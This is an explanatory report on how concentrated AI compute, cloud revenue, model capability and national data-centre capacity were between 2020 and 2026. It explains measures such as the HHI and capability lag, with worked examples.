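# AI concentration and diffusion from 2020 to 2026: the empirical record

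## What concentration means and how it is measured

Between 2020 and 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) grew from a specialised branch of software into a product that a handful of companies build and hundreds of millions of people use. Some observers hold that AI gathers power in a few companies and states, while others hold that it spreads power to many people. Concentration is the degree to which a few holders have most of something, such as chips, revenue, users or capability. Diffusion is the spread of a technology's use, or of the ability to build it, to more people, firms and countries.

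Concentration and diffusion can happen at once because the layers of the industry have different costs. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, needs a great deal of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of the world's AI compute belongs to hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts five in the United States: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* traces this to fixed costs, because only firms that can finance huge projects themselves, or reserve scarce capacity years ahead, can pay for the chips, networking, electricity and cooling. A person needs only a phone to use the finished model. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that concentration falls along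 the supply chain towards the user: a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, while no provider has a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many competing models.

The layers also affect one another. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that better models attract customers, whose payments finance the next round of data centres. Wider use can therefore add to concentration in chips. Measured concentration also depends on whether one looks at firms or countries. Akimitsu found that frontier model development was spread across many firms but heavily concentrated in two countries, the United States and China.

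### A short timeline

In 2020 the American company OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that outside developers could use through an online interface but could not download. Models like this, available only through the developer's products or approved partners, are called closed. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. It passed one million users in five days and reached 400 million by February 2025, according to *Measuring AI Diffusion* by Misra, Wang and colleagues.

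Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, had been available for years, but the first widely used ones that could chat like ChatGPT came out in 2023. They included Falcon-40B from the United Arab Emirates and Mistral 7B from France, and they were well behind GPT-4. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into one score, Mistral 7B scores 111 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.

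DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 and came within a few ECI points of OpenAI's best public model from the month before. Within days, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT among free apps in Apple's US store. The most recent shift is toward AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing and testing software with little supervision. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) dates their take-off to November 2025, so they spread mostly in 2026. In July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi-K3, the largest open-weight model at the time.

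### The measures

The simplest measure adds up the largest shares. If s₁ is the largest share in per cent, s₂ the next largest and so on, then

top-three share = s₁ + s₂ + s₃

and the top-five share adds two more terms. The sum hides how the leaders divide it: three firms with 20% each and a giant with 58% beside two firms with 1% each both score 60.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) squares each share before adding, so that large holders weigh more:

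HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index runs from near 0 to 10,000, the score of a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, in the 2023 merger guidelines, calls a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Five equal firms score 2,000, above that threshold, and six score 1,667, below it. A merger of firms with percentage shares a and b raises the index by 2ab. The US agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and leaves either the market above 1,800 or the merged firm with a share above 30%. The firms can rebut this presumption.

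The threshold for calling a market highly concentrated is a convention. It was 1,800 from 1982, rose to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023. A market scoring 2,000 therefore counted as highly concentrated in 2005 but not in 2015. According to *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines*, a note by the law firm Vedder, the agencies kept the 2023 guidelines under the next administration.

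The Gini coefficient measures inequality among all the holders on a list. Rank the n holders from smallest (i = 1) to largest (i = n), and let xᵢ be what holder i has. Then

G = 2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n × total) − (n + 1)/n

Zero means that everyone has the same amount, and a value close to 1 means that one holder has nearly everything.

An analyst can compare two groups by subtraction or division. If 40% of people in one country use AI and 20% do in another, the gap is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 2. When both figures are growing, the gap and the ratio often move in opposite directions.

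Capability lag turns a difference in quality into time. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the plainest formula. For an open model released on date D with score S,

lag = D − T

where T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S. Epoch AI does something more elaborate. For each day it takes the best open-weight model available and looks for the most recent date on which the best model of all was not significantly better, allowing for statistical error in both scores. From January to May 2026 this gave an average lag of four months. If the open model's central score has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six. The average difference over the same period was 8 ECI points, and since Epoch AI found the frontier rising by 14 points a year, that is about seven months of progress. The choice of method alone can therefore nearly double the answer.

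All of these lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. It requires a forecast and can be much longer. The analyst scaling01 put Kimi-K3's backward-looking lag at about five months. The American developer Anthropic had launched a stronger model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Based on scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would match it in March 2027, a forward-looking lag of eleven months.

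### One invented market

Suppose eleven firms sell chatbots. In the first year, firm A has 40% of users, B has 12%, C has 8%, and eight small firms have 5% each. In the second year, A has 30%, B has 21%, C has 17%, and the small firms have 4% each. The total number of users triples from 100 million to 300 million. They live in two countries with 500 million working-age people each. The richer country goes from 80 million users to 200 million, and the poorer from 20 million to 100 million.

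| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's share | 40% | 30% | more even |
| Top-three share | 60% | 68% | less even |
| Top-five share | 70% | 76% | less even |
| HHI | 2,008 | 1,758 | more even |
| Effective number of firms | 5.0 | 5.7 | more even |
| Gini coefficient (firms) | 0.39 | 0.43 | less even |
| Gap in use between the countries | 12 points | 20 points | less even |
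| Ratio of use between the countries | 4 | 2 | more even |
| Users of each small firm | 5 million | 12 million | growth |

Every row describes the same events. The leader has lost a quarter of its share and the HHI has dropped below the 1,800 line, yet the top three hold more of the market than before. The measures diverge because the HHI squares each firm's share, which gives changes in large shares more weight. A's loss takes 700 points off the index, the gains of B and C put back only 522, and the shrinking small firms take off another 72. It would be accurate to report either that A is declining or that three firms increasingly dominate the market. If B and C merged in the second year, the HHI would rise by 2 × 21 × 17 = 714 points, well past the agencies' test.

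The same market can also illustrate gaps in capability. Suppose A's best model scores 140 in January, 145 in June and 152 in December, and C releases a model scoring 145 in December. C is seven points behind, and its backward lag is six months because A scored 145 in June. If C improves by seven points a year, it will take twelve months to reach A's December level, and by then A will probably have improved further.

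Data problems can affect these measures more than real changes in concentration do. Market reports often group small firms together as "other". In the second year that group holds 32% of the market, and an analyst who squares its share as if it were one firm gets an HHI of 2,654 instead of 1,758. Akimitsu does not square such remainders, so the resulting figures are lower bounds. The Gini coefficient, by contrast, depends on how many tiny holders the list includes. Adding eleven start-ups with almost no users to the second year raises the Gini from 0.43 to 0.72 but leaves the HHI at 1,758.

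*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the largest map of the industry so far. It covers business relationships between AI organisations, extracted from more than 13,000 public documents. Between late 2022 and mid-2026, the number of participants grew, and the Gini coefficient, the share of the top 10% and the effective number of firms (1/HHI) all trended upward. Cen and colleagues count all three trends as signs of rising concentration, but a higher effective number of firms means a lower HHI, which indicates less concentration. Their shares are based on relationships rather than sales, and they expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration.

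### Five things one might count

A concentration formula can be applied to compute, revenue, usage, capability lead or political influence, and most of the disagreement about AI and power starts with that choice.

Control of compute is one direct measure of concentration, because a developer cannot train or serve a model without compute. Akimitsu argues that whoever controls an input that nobody else can supply also controls the output that requires it. An owner of scarce chips can refuse a customer, ration capacity or set the price. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), however, distinguishes "mighty" measures of performance, on which extra compute brings a lasting advantage, from "meek" ones, on which performance has a ceiling in the terms people care about. On a meek measure, the big spender's lead shrinks because better hardware and algorithms eventually let a developer with a fixed budget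 perform nearly as well. Chip counts therefore indicate lasting power only for mighty abilities, and which abilities are mighty is still an open question. Chip owners are also often not the users. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from hyperscalers and other cloud companies.

Revenue shows how much customers will pay for a product, which is fair evidence that they depend on it. Firms can also spend it on chips, staff and lobbyists. The economist Luigi Zingales, whose work Akimitsu draws on, describes a loop in which market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to seek political power, which then protects its market. But customers can depend heavily on a product they spend little on. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises that cost by about θ%. Gallium, a metal in some chips, has a θ close to zero,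 so its sellers earn little and its price hardly matters to chipmakers, but those chips cannot be made without it. Revenue figures would therefore not show the power China has over this supply. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, began requiring export licenses in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

Usage matters because a company whose chatbot answers a large part of a population's questions has some influence over what those people believe to be true. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) calls this informational power and divides it into epistemic power, over what counts as fact, and narrative power, over how people interpret the facts. Usage is also the natural measure for anyone who thinks AI makes its users more powerful, though it then measures the users' power rather than the provider's. The main objection is that counting users gives equal weight to someone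 who asks for a recipe and someone who runs a business on AI agents, even though the first can easily switch to a rival.

A lead in capability could matter more than anything on a balance sheet. scaling01 argues that software engineers of superhuman skill would give whoever controls them a gigantic strategic advantage, so a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. But a lead can only be measured relative to a chosen test. The central complaint of *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) is that whoever designs a benchmark decides which abilities count, how much each weighs and when the test retires. Kimi-K3, for example, beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, but it trailed the American frontier by about a month and a half on one popular index and by about five months on the ECI. The lag also varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*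 puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Developers sometimes hold back their best models, so public tests can't measure them.

Political influence is the closest of the five to power itself, since it concerns who writes the rules that bind everyone else. It is also the hardest to measure. Disclosure records list money spent and meetings held, which reflect a company's efforts to gain influence rather than its success. A company may spend heavily because it is losing an argument, or spend nothing because officials already agree with it.

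Compute and capability mainly indicate what a company or government that has them could do to others in future, while revenue and usage show existing dependence. Someone worried about a small group seizing control will look first at compute and capability, and someone worried about prices or the news will look first at revenue and usage. Both choices are reasonable, but the two people will often cite different figures when they argue about concentration.

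### Why share is not power

Economists have long warned against inferring market power from market share. Carl Shapiro, one of several whom Akimitsu cites, argues that concentration is not by itself a reliable measure of market power, because efficient firms may be winning customers. Judging a firm's power requires knowing why its share rose and whether its customers could leave. A company whose chatbot has 60% of users has limited power over them if they can easily switch to a free rival of equal quality, but much more if it also stores their files, supplies their office software and had the chatbot preinstalled on their phones.

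How the market is defined matters as much. Akimitsu reports research that found concentration in the United States rose nationally from 1990 to 2014 but fell in local markets. A market share is most informative when products outside the market are hard to substitute for those inside it. Shares of a single step in chipmaking are therefore more informative than shares of "AI" as a whole.

Even real market power is only part of power over people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely diffused access is automatically safe, and that the consequences depend on accountability, on whether people can contest decisions and on who holds authority in practice. The consequences of a 40% market share, for example, depend on whether the firm answers to courts, regulators and customers who have alternatives.

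### More access and more inequality

In the invented market, the poorer country gained 80 million users and its rate of use rose from 4% to 20%, while the richer country gained 120 million users. Access grew in both countries. The gap between their rates of use widened in percentage points, but the ratio halved. Both can happen at once because a group that starts ahead can grow more slowly in proportion and still add more people.

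Measured AI use also depends on the denominator. Using Microsoft's data, Misra and colleagues estimate that 12% of working-age people in Zambia use AI, but 34% of those with internet access do. The low overall rate suggests that AI has largely not reached Zambia, but people there seem to take it up quickly once they get online.

Whether absolute or relative access matters more depends on how people use the technology. A farmer who gets a correct diagnosis of a crop disease benefits regardless of how good the neighbours' tools are. In a lawsuit, a price war or an election campaign, a tool's value depends mostly on how it compares with the other side's, so a person whose access doubles while an opponent's grows tenfold may end up weaker than before.

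## Who owns and uses AI computing power

Companies that buy AI chips rarely say how many they have, so every ownership figure is an estimate. Epoch AI uses reported revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips each seller has sold, then divides those chips among the buyers. It adds up different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, based on the H100 chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. A chip rated for twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as two.

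Most of the work of estimating who owns AI compute concerns Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's supply. Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, but not how much each one contributes. Financial analysts estimate the individual shares. In January 2025, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft and 9.3% to Meta. Epoch AI averages such estimates, converts them to shares of data centre revenue and compares the results with each buyer's capital spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data centre sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, Meta would have devoted a shrinking part of its capital spending to Nvidia hardware during a building boom. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised its estimate to about 13%.

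It also allows for bulk discounts. If the hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and pay a fraction d less than other buyers, each of their dollars buys

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average dollar. With h at 50% and d between 5% and 10%, this adds 3% to 6% to their chip counts.

The method works best for companies that disclose a lot. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, publishes the power capacity of its data centres, and from this Epoch AI estimates that it had 781,000 H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. At typical rental prices, that fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion during the year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. But Epoch AI cannot identify the individual owners of roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute, and the amount smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 could be anywhere from 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The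 method also counts chips as owned once Nvidia has booked the sale, although some are still with a server maker at that point.

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, around five million H100-equivalents, and Meta owned roughly a tenth. The five hold about 60% of Nvidia's chips, but their share of all compute is higher because Google and Amazon also own chips they designed themselves (TPUs and Trainium, respectively). The series starts in 2024 because coverage of earlier years is too thin.

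The analysts' breakdowns stop in early 2025, so estimates of the later part of the rise depend partly on Epoch AI's judgement. Nvidia's statements about its largest customers limit how far off the total can be. In the quarter ending January 2026, Nvidia said that its other customers were growing faster, which hints at a change.

These shares give a range for the HHI for chip ownership. Google contributes 25² = 625 points. The other four hyperscalers hold 46% between them and add at least 529 points, which is what they would add if they were all the same size. The index is therefore at least 1,154. It would be no higher than about 1,600 even if Microsoft were as large as Google, provided no owner outside the five were bigger than CoreWeave, at about 4%. Chip ownership therefore falls below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market, even though five companies hold 71% of the chips.

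### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five frontier developers were using in December 2025, rather than how much they owned. Frontier developers are organisations that train models at or near the highest capability of their time. The estimates include computing power used for research, training and serving customers.

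| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
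| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company |

OpenAI's figure is among the more reliable in the table. The company disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this power into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also gives a separate estimate of 1.64 million, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, which is close to the 1.74 million in the table.

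Anthropic's figure is less well supported because it comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or may pay less because it relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips.

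It is hard to estimate how much computing power Google and Meta devote to frontier AI because they also use their AI chips for other work. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with services such as recommendation systems. Google owns far more chips than OpenAI rents, but it is unclear which had more compute for frontier AI. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram and its other services.

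The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Their exact share depends on how long new chips take to install. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the medians in the table add up to 6.1 million. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of those sold were running, and the five developers' share was 38%. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running, and the share was just over half. The remaining chips probably served smaller language-model developers, companies running open-weight models, recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology and robotics.

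### The arithmetic of consolidation

OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had roughly quadrupled its compute in each of the two previous years, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI asks what would happen if the two companies started at 20% and kept up that pace. Their share after t years would be

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

It would double in ln 2 / ln (4/3) = 2.4 years and reach 80% in just under five.

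Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the formula breaks down before it reaches 80%. After a little over four years, the pair would hold two-thirds of the total, and its growth would use up every chip the world adds. From then on, everyone else's stock would have to shrink unless the pair slowed down or world production sped up.

Speeding up production would be expensive. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and already took most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. If the leading developers had no more of other people's chips to take over, that spending would have to more than double every year for their computing power to keep quadrupling, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Supply was already tight in 2026. The hyperscalers were on course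 to spend nearly $700 billion that year and still could not meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

The largest developers could also run out of money, since they plan projects that cost far more than they earn. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looked at Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first constraint. Competition is another possible constraint. Google and Meta can give their own laboratories more of the chips they already own, and customers may move to open-weight models that run on anyone's hardware.

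In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

How this changes OpenAI and Anthropic's joint share of the world's compute depends on the price of compute. Suppose that the world's stock keeps tripling and that OpenAI starts with 59% of the pair's chips, as in the table. If a dollar buys the same amount of compute every year, OpenAI's share stays flat, Anthropic's grows, and their joint share takes 4.3 years to double. If a dollar buys 30% more each year, which is how fast chips have historically improved, the joint share doubles in less than two years. In early 2026, however, rental prices rose by about 30%. Epoch AI's doubling time of two and a half years is a reasonable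 middle figure, but a change in rental prices could make it much shorter or longer.

### Cloud market shares

Data on cloud revenue go back further than data on chip ownership. The market research firm Synergy Research Group estimates quarterly business spending on cloud infrastructure, meaning rented computing power and storage, platforms for building software, and private clouds that a provider hosts for one customer. Spending was about $33 billion in the third quarter of 2020, based on the 37% growth that ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market* reported a year later. By the third quarter of 2026 it was $168 billion.

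| Quarter | Market | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2021 | $45 billion | 33% | 20% | 10% | 63% | 1,589 |
| Q3 2025 | $107 billion | 29% | 20% | 13% | 62% | 1,410 |
| Q4 2025 | $119 billion | 28% | 21% | 14% | 63% | 1,421 |
| Q2 2026 | $143 billion | 28% | 20% | 15% | 63% | 1,409 |
| Q3 2026 | $168 billion | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 1,293 |

The top-three share has hardly changed in five years. Amazon lost seven points and Google gained six, which made the leaders more equal and lowered the sum of their squared shares by about 300. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) sums the squared shares of all firms, including the smaller ones. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) lists enough of these to estimate the HHI for the latest quarter: Oracle and Alibaba with 4% each, SpaceX with 3%, Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce with 2% each,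 and a dozen others with about 1%. The resulting HHI is about 1,360, equivalent to 7.4 firms of equal size. In 2021 it was at least 1,589, equivalent to at most 6.3 such firms. Synergy rounds its shares to whole percentages, which could shift either figure by about 60 points, but that is too little to account for the fall.

Some reports give the three leaders a larger share. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives them 67% of the market, although the individual shares it lists add up to 63%. For the last quarter of 2025, CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q4 2025; Google Grows, AWS’ Lead Narrows* gives them 68%, but the shares in TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, which come from the same Synergy data, also add up to 63%. Rounding the three shares could account for at most 1.5 percentage points of either gap. The higher figures most likely cover only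 the public cloud, where many customers share a provider's machines, and leave out hosted private clouds. Synergy published both figures in 2021, when the three companies had 63% of the whole market and 70% of the public cloud.

Other trackers define the cloud market differently. Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Hits $102.6 Billion* gives Google an 11% share for the third quarter of 2025, two percentage points below Synergy's figure.

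The cloud and chip series overlap for only two years, during which both rose. According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), the three leading providers' share of the cloud market rose from 61% in the third quarter of 2023 to 63% two years later. It had fallen back to 61% by the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI's ownership series does not yet cover. The two series would differ even if their dates matched, because cloud revenue includes ordinary storage and business software and excludes chips that companies keep for their own use. Meta, for example, owns about a tenth of the world's AI compute but is not among Synergy's leading providers.

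### New entrants and rival landlords

CoreWeave had 17,000 chips at the end of 2022 and about half a million by the end of 2025. It entered Synergy's top ten in late 2025, and SpaceX and Anthropic followed in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX joined by acquiring xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many of the newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that he expects consolidation, so their arrival may make the market less concentrated only for a short time.

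Anthropic rents nearly all of its chips, so its place in the ranking shows that cloud revenue is a poor guide to who owns the hardware. When a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Amazon, the same machines may generate revenue for both companies.

Competing developers now also rent computing power from one another. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than twice what Anthropic spent on cloud computing in 2025. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, and it supplies capacity to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models compete with its own.

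These contracts can support either view of concentration. They let a developer with money but few chips reach the frontier, and competition among providers gives it some protection. But the provider may be a rival that needs the same capacity for its own models, and a developer that loses a data centre of that size cannot quickly replace it in a tight market. The terms that would settle the question, such as notice periods and priority in a shortage, are mostly confidential.

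Nearly all of these companies depend on Nvidia, which had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of the world total. Its largest customers provide half of its data centre revenue, which gives them some leverage, and they pay 5% to 10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies do. Google has gone furthest in building an alternative. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter and more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

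The number of companies designing AI chips can grow without adding any manufacturers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's leading AI chips and those of Nvidia's main American rivals, Google, Amazon and AMD, so a long stoppage at TSMC's plants would cut off all four. The ownership and cloud shares do not reflect this dependence, because TSMC uses hardly any AI chips itself and sells no cloud services.

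### What compute cannot show

In May 2026, Epoch AI described Meta as spending heavily to catch up in frontier AI, although Meta's lab had about as much compute as Anthropic, within the margin of error. Meta could be behind with similar compute partly because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips.

Algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outside estimates had usually been too high. Anthropic's largest models may well have used more, as Vladimir Nesov points out in the LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform*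 (2026).

For a company of Anthropic's size, 10²⁶ operations is a small amount. An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the fleet in the table could perform that many in about twelve hours at full speed, or in a day and a half at a third of that speed. Developers need so many chips because they also serve customers and run experiments. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. These experiments produce better algorithms, which is why Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A large fleet may therefore help a company most by letting it discover methods sooner.

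How long that advantage lasts depends on how quickly others can reproduce the result. If a follower has 1/k of the leader's compute, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the follower arrives after

lag = ln k / ln r

years, provided it learns the new methods as they appear. Ho and colleagues had put r at about 3 for the years 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025, included improvements made after the initial training, and got 16 to 60. With a tenth of the leader's compute, a follower would be about two years behind at the lower rate and seven to ten months behind at the higher ones. An identical distribution of chips could thus go with a wide gap in capability or a narrow one.

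The formula also assumes that a new method helps small and large developers equally, but many methods do not. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of a model for each input. The design might save a tenth of the compute in a small training run and three-quarters in one 100,000 times larger. A follower with few chips could then copy the leader's method exactly and still benefit much less.

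## Which countries have the data centres and the models

Analysts estimate each country's share of AI compute from lists of known machines, customs records and satellite images. The United States is far ahead of China in all of these sources, but the size of its lead depends on what the analyst counts.

Epoch AI keeps a database of GPU clusters, large groups of AI chips that work together. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance in the database and China had 15%. The entries come largely from company announcements and press reports, and *US vs China*, a website that compares the two countries, estimates that they cover 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public. If secrecy hides more machines in China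 than in the United States, the true American share is below three-quarters.

### Following the chips

Customs records can reveal chips that their owners never announce. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which makes it easier to trace where they go next. Epoch AI combines these records with estimates of domestic production in a database of AI chip imports, last updated on 12 November 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they were weaker on average, partly because of US export controls.

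Ordinary trade statistics would badly understate the American share. The United States reported $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, and AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that these imports and domestic production together account for only half of the chips the country consumes. Most of the rest probably arrives inside servers, phones and other finished goods, so an analyst has to track trade in servers as well as chips. Two countries can also record the same trade differently. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap as possible evidence of smuggling.

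Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If those chips used as much power per H100-equivalent as OpenAI's fleet, they would amount to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is near the top of Epoch AI's range, although the 1.5-gigawatt figure is about a year newer than Epoch AI's estimate.

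### Horinger and China's own chips

Epoch AI also estimates the size of individual data centres from satellite images and permits. By September 2026, its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI compute. In July it had covered just over 60, of which only three were in China, according to Liang (2026) in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*.

One large Chinese site is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 81,000 in August 2026, with 170 megawatts of power for its computers and a cost of $6.4 billion. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. It estimates the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment on the buildings,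 and judges whether a building is running from signs such as blurred fan blades, water vapour and parked cars. It then estimates the number of chips from company disclosures and the types of chip available at the time.

Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice as much as OpenAI's fleet needed at the end of 2025. China's share of world compute therefore looks much larger in gigawatts than in operations per second. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts it at 11.5% in gigawatts but about 5% in H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's data on chip ownership. That 5% is half the figure from the import database. Smuggled chips, about 3% of the world total, could account for much of the difference if the ownership data leave them out.

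Epoch AI reported that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China in the year to early 2026, at least on paper, because official Nvidia exports had paused. But it expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, but it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte by then.

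### Why estimates of the American share differ

The US share can be below a third or above nine-tenths, depending on the analyst's choices. The last three rows below are calculations from Epoch AI's figures.

| What the analyst counts | US share |
|---|---|
| Known clusters, May 2025 | about 75% |
| Compute delivered since 2022, by location | 72% |
| Compute that US companies own anywhere, end of 2025 | at least 78% |
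| Eleven largest planned sites in the 2025 cluster database | 49% |
| The same sites without one rumoured campus | 28% |

Planned sites affect countries' shares the most. Eleven of those in the 2025 database would have more than a million H100-equivalents each, and the American ones account for about half of the eleven sites' combined capacity. But Epoch AI rates the largest American project, a Meta campus that might cost $200 billion, as unlikely. Without it the US share falls to 28%, mainly because a single five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi makes up so much of the remaining capacity. These estimates are based on little more than the power capacity that developers have announced, and the list has no Chinese projects of this size. The Federal Reserve staff left China out of their chart of planned capacity for lack of information.

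The American share is higher when counted by owner. Adding CoreWeave and SpaceX to the hyperscalers' 71% gives about 78% of the world total. Using the 5% figure for China, the American share of the combined US and Chinese total is 78 / (78 + 5) = 94%.

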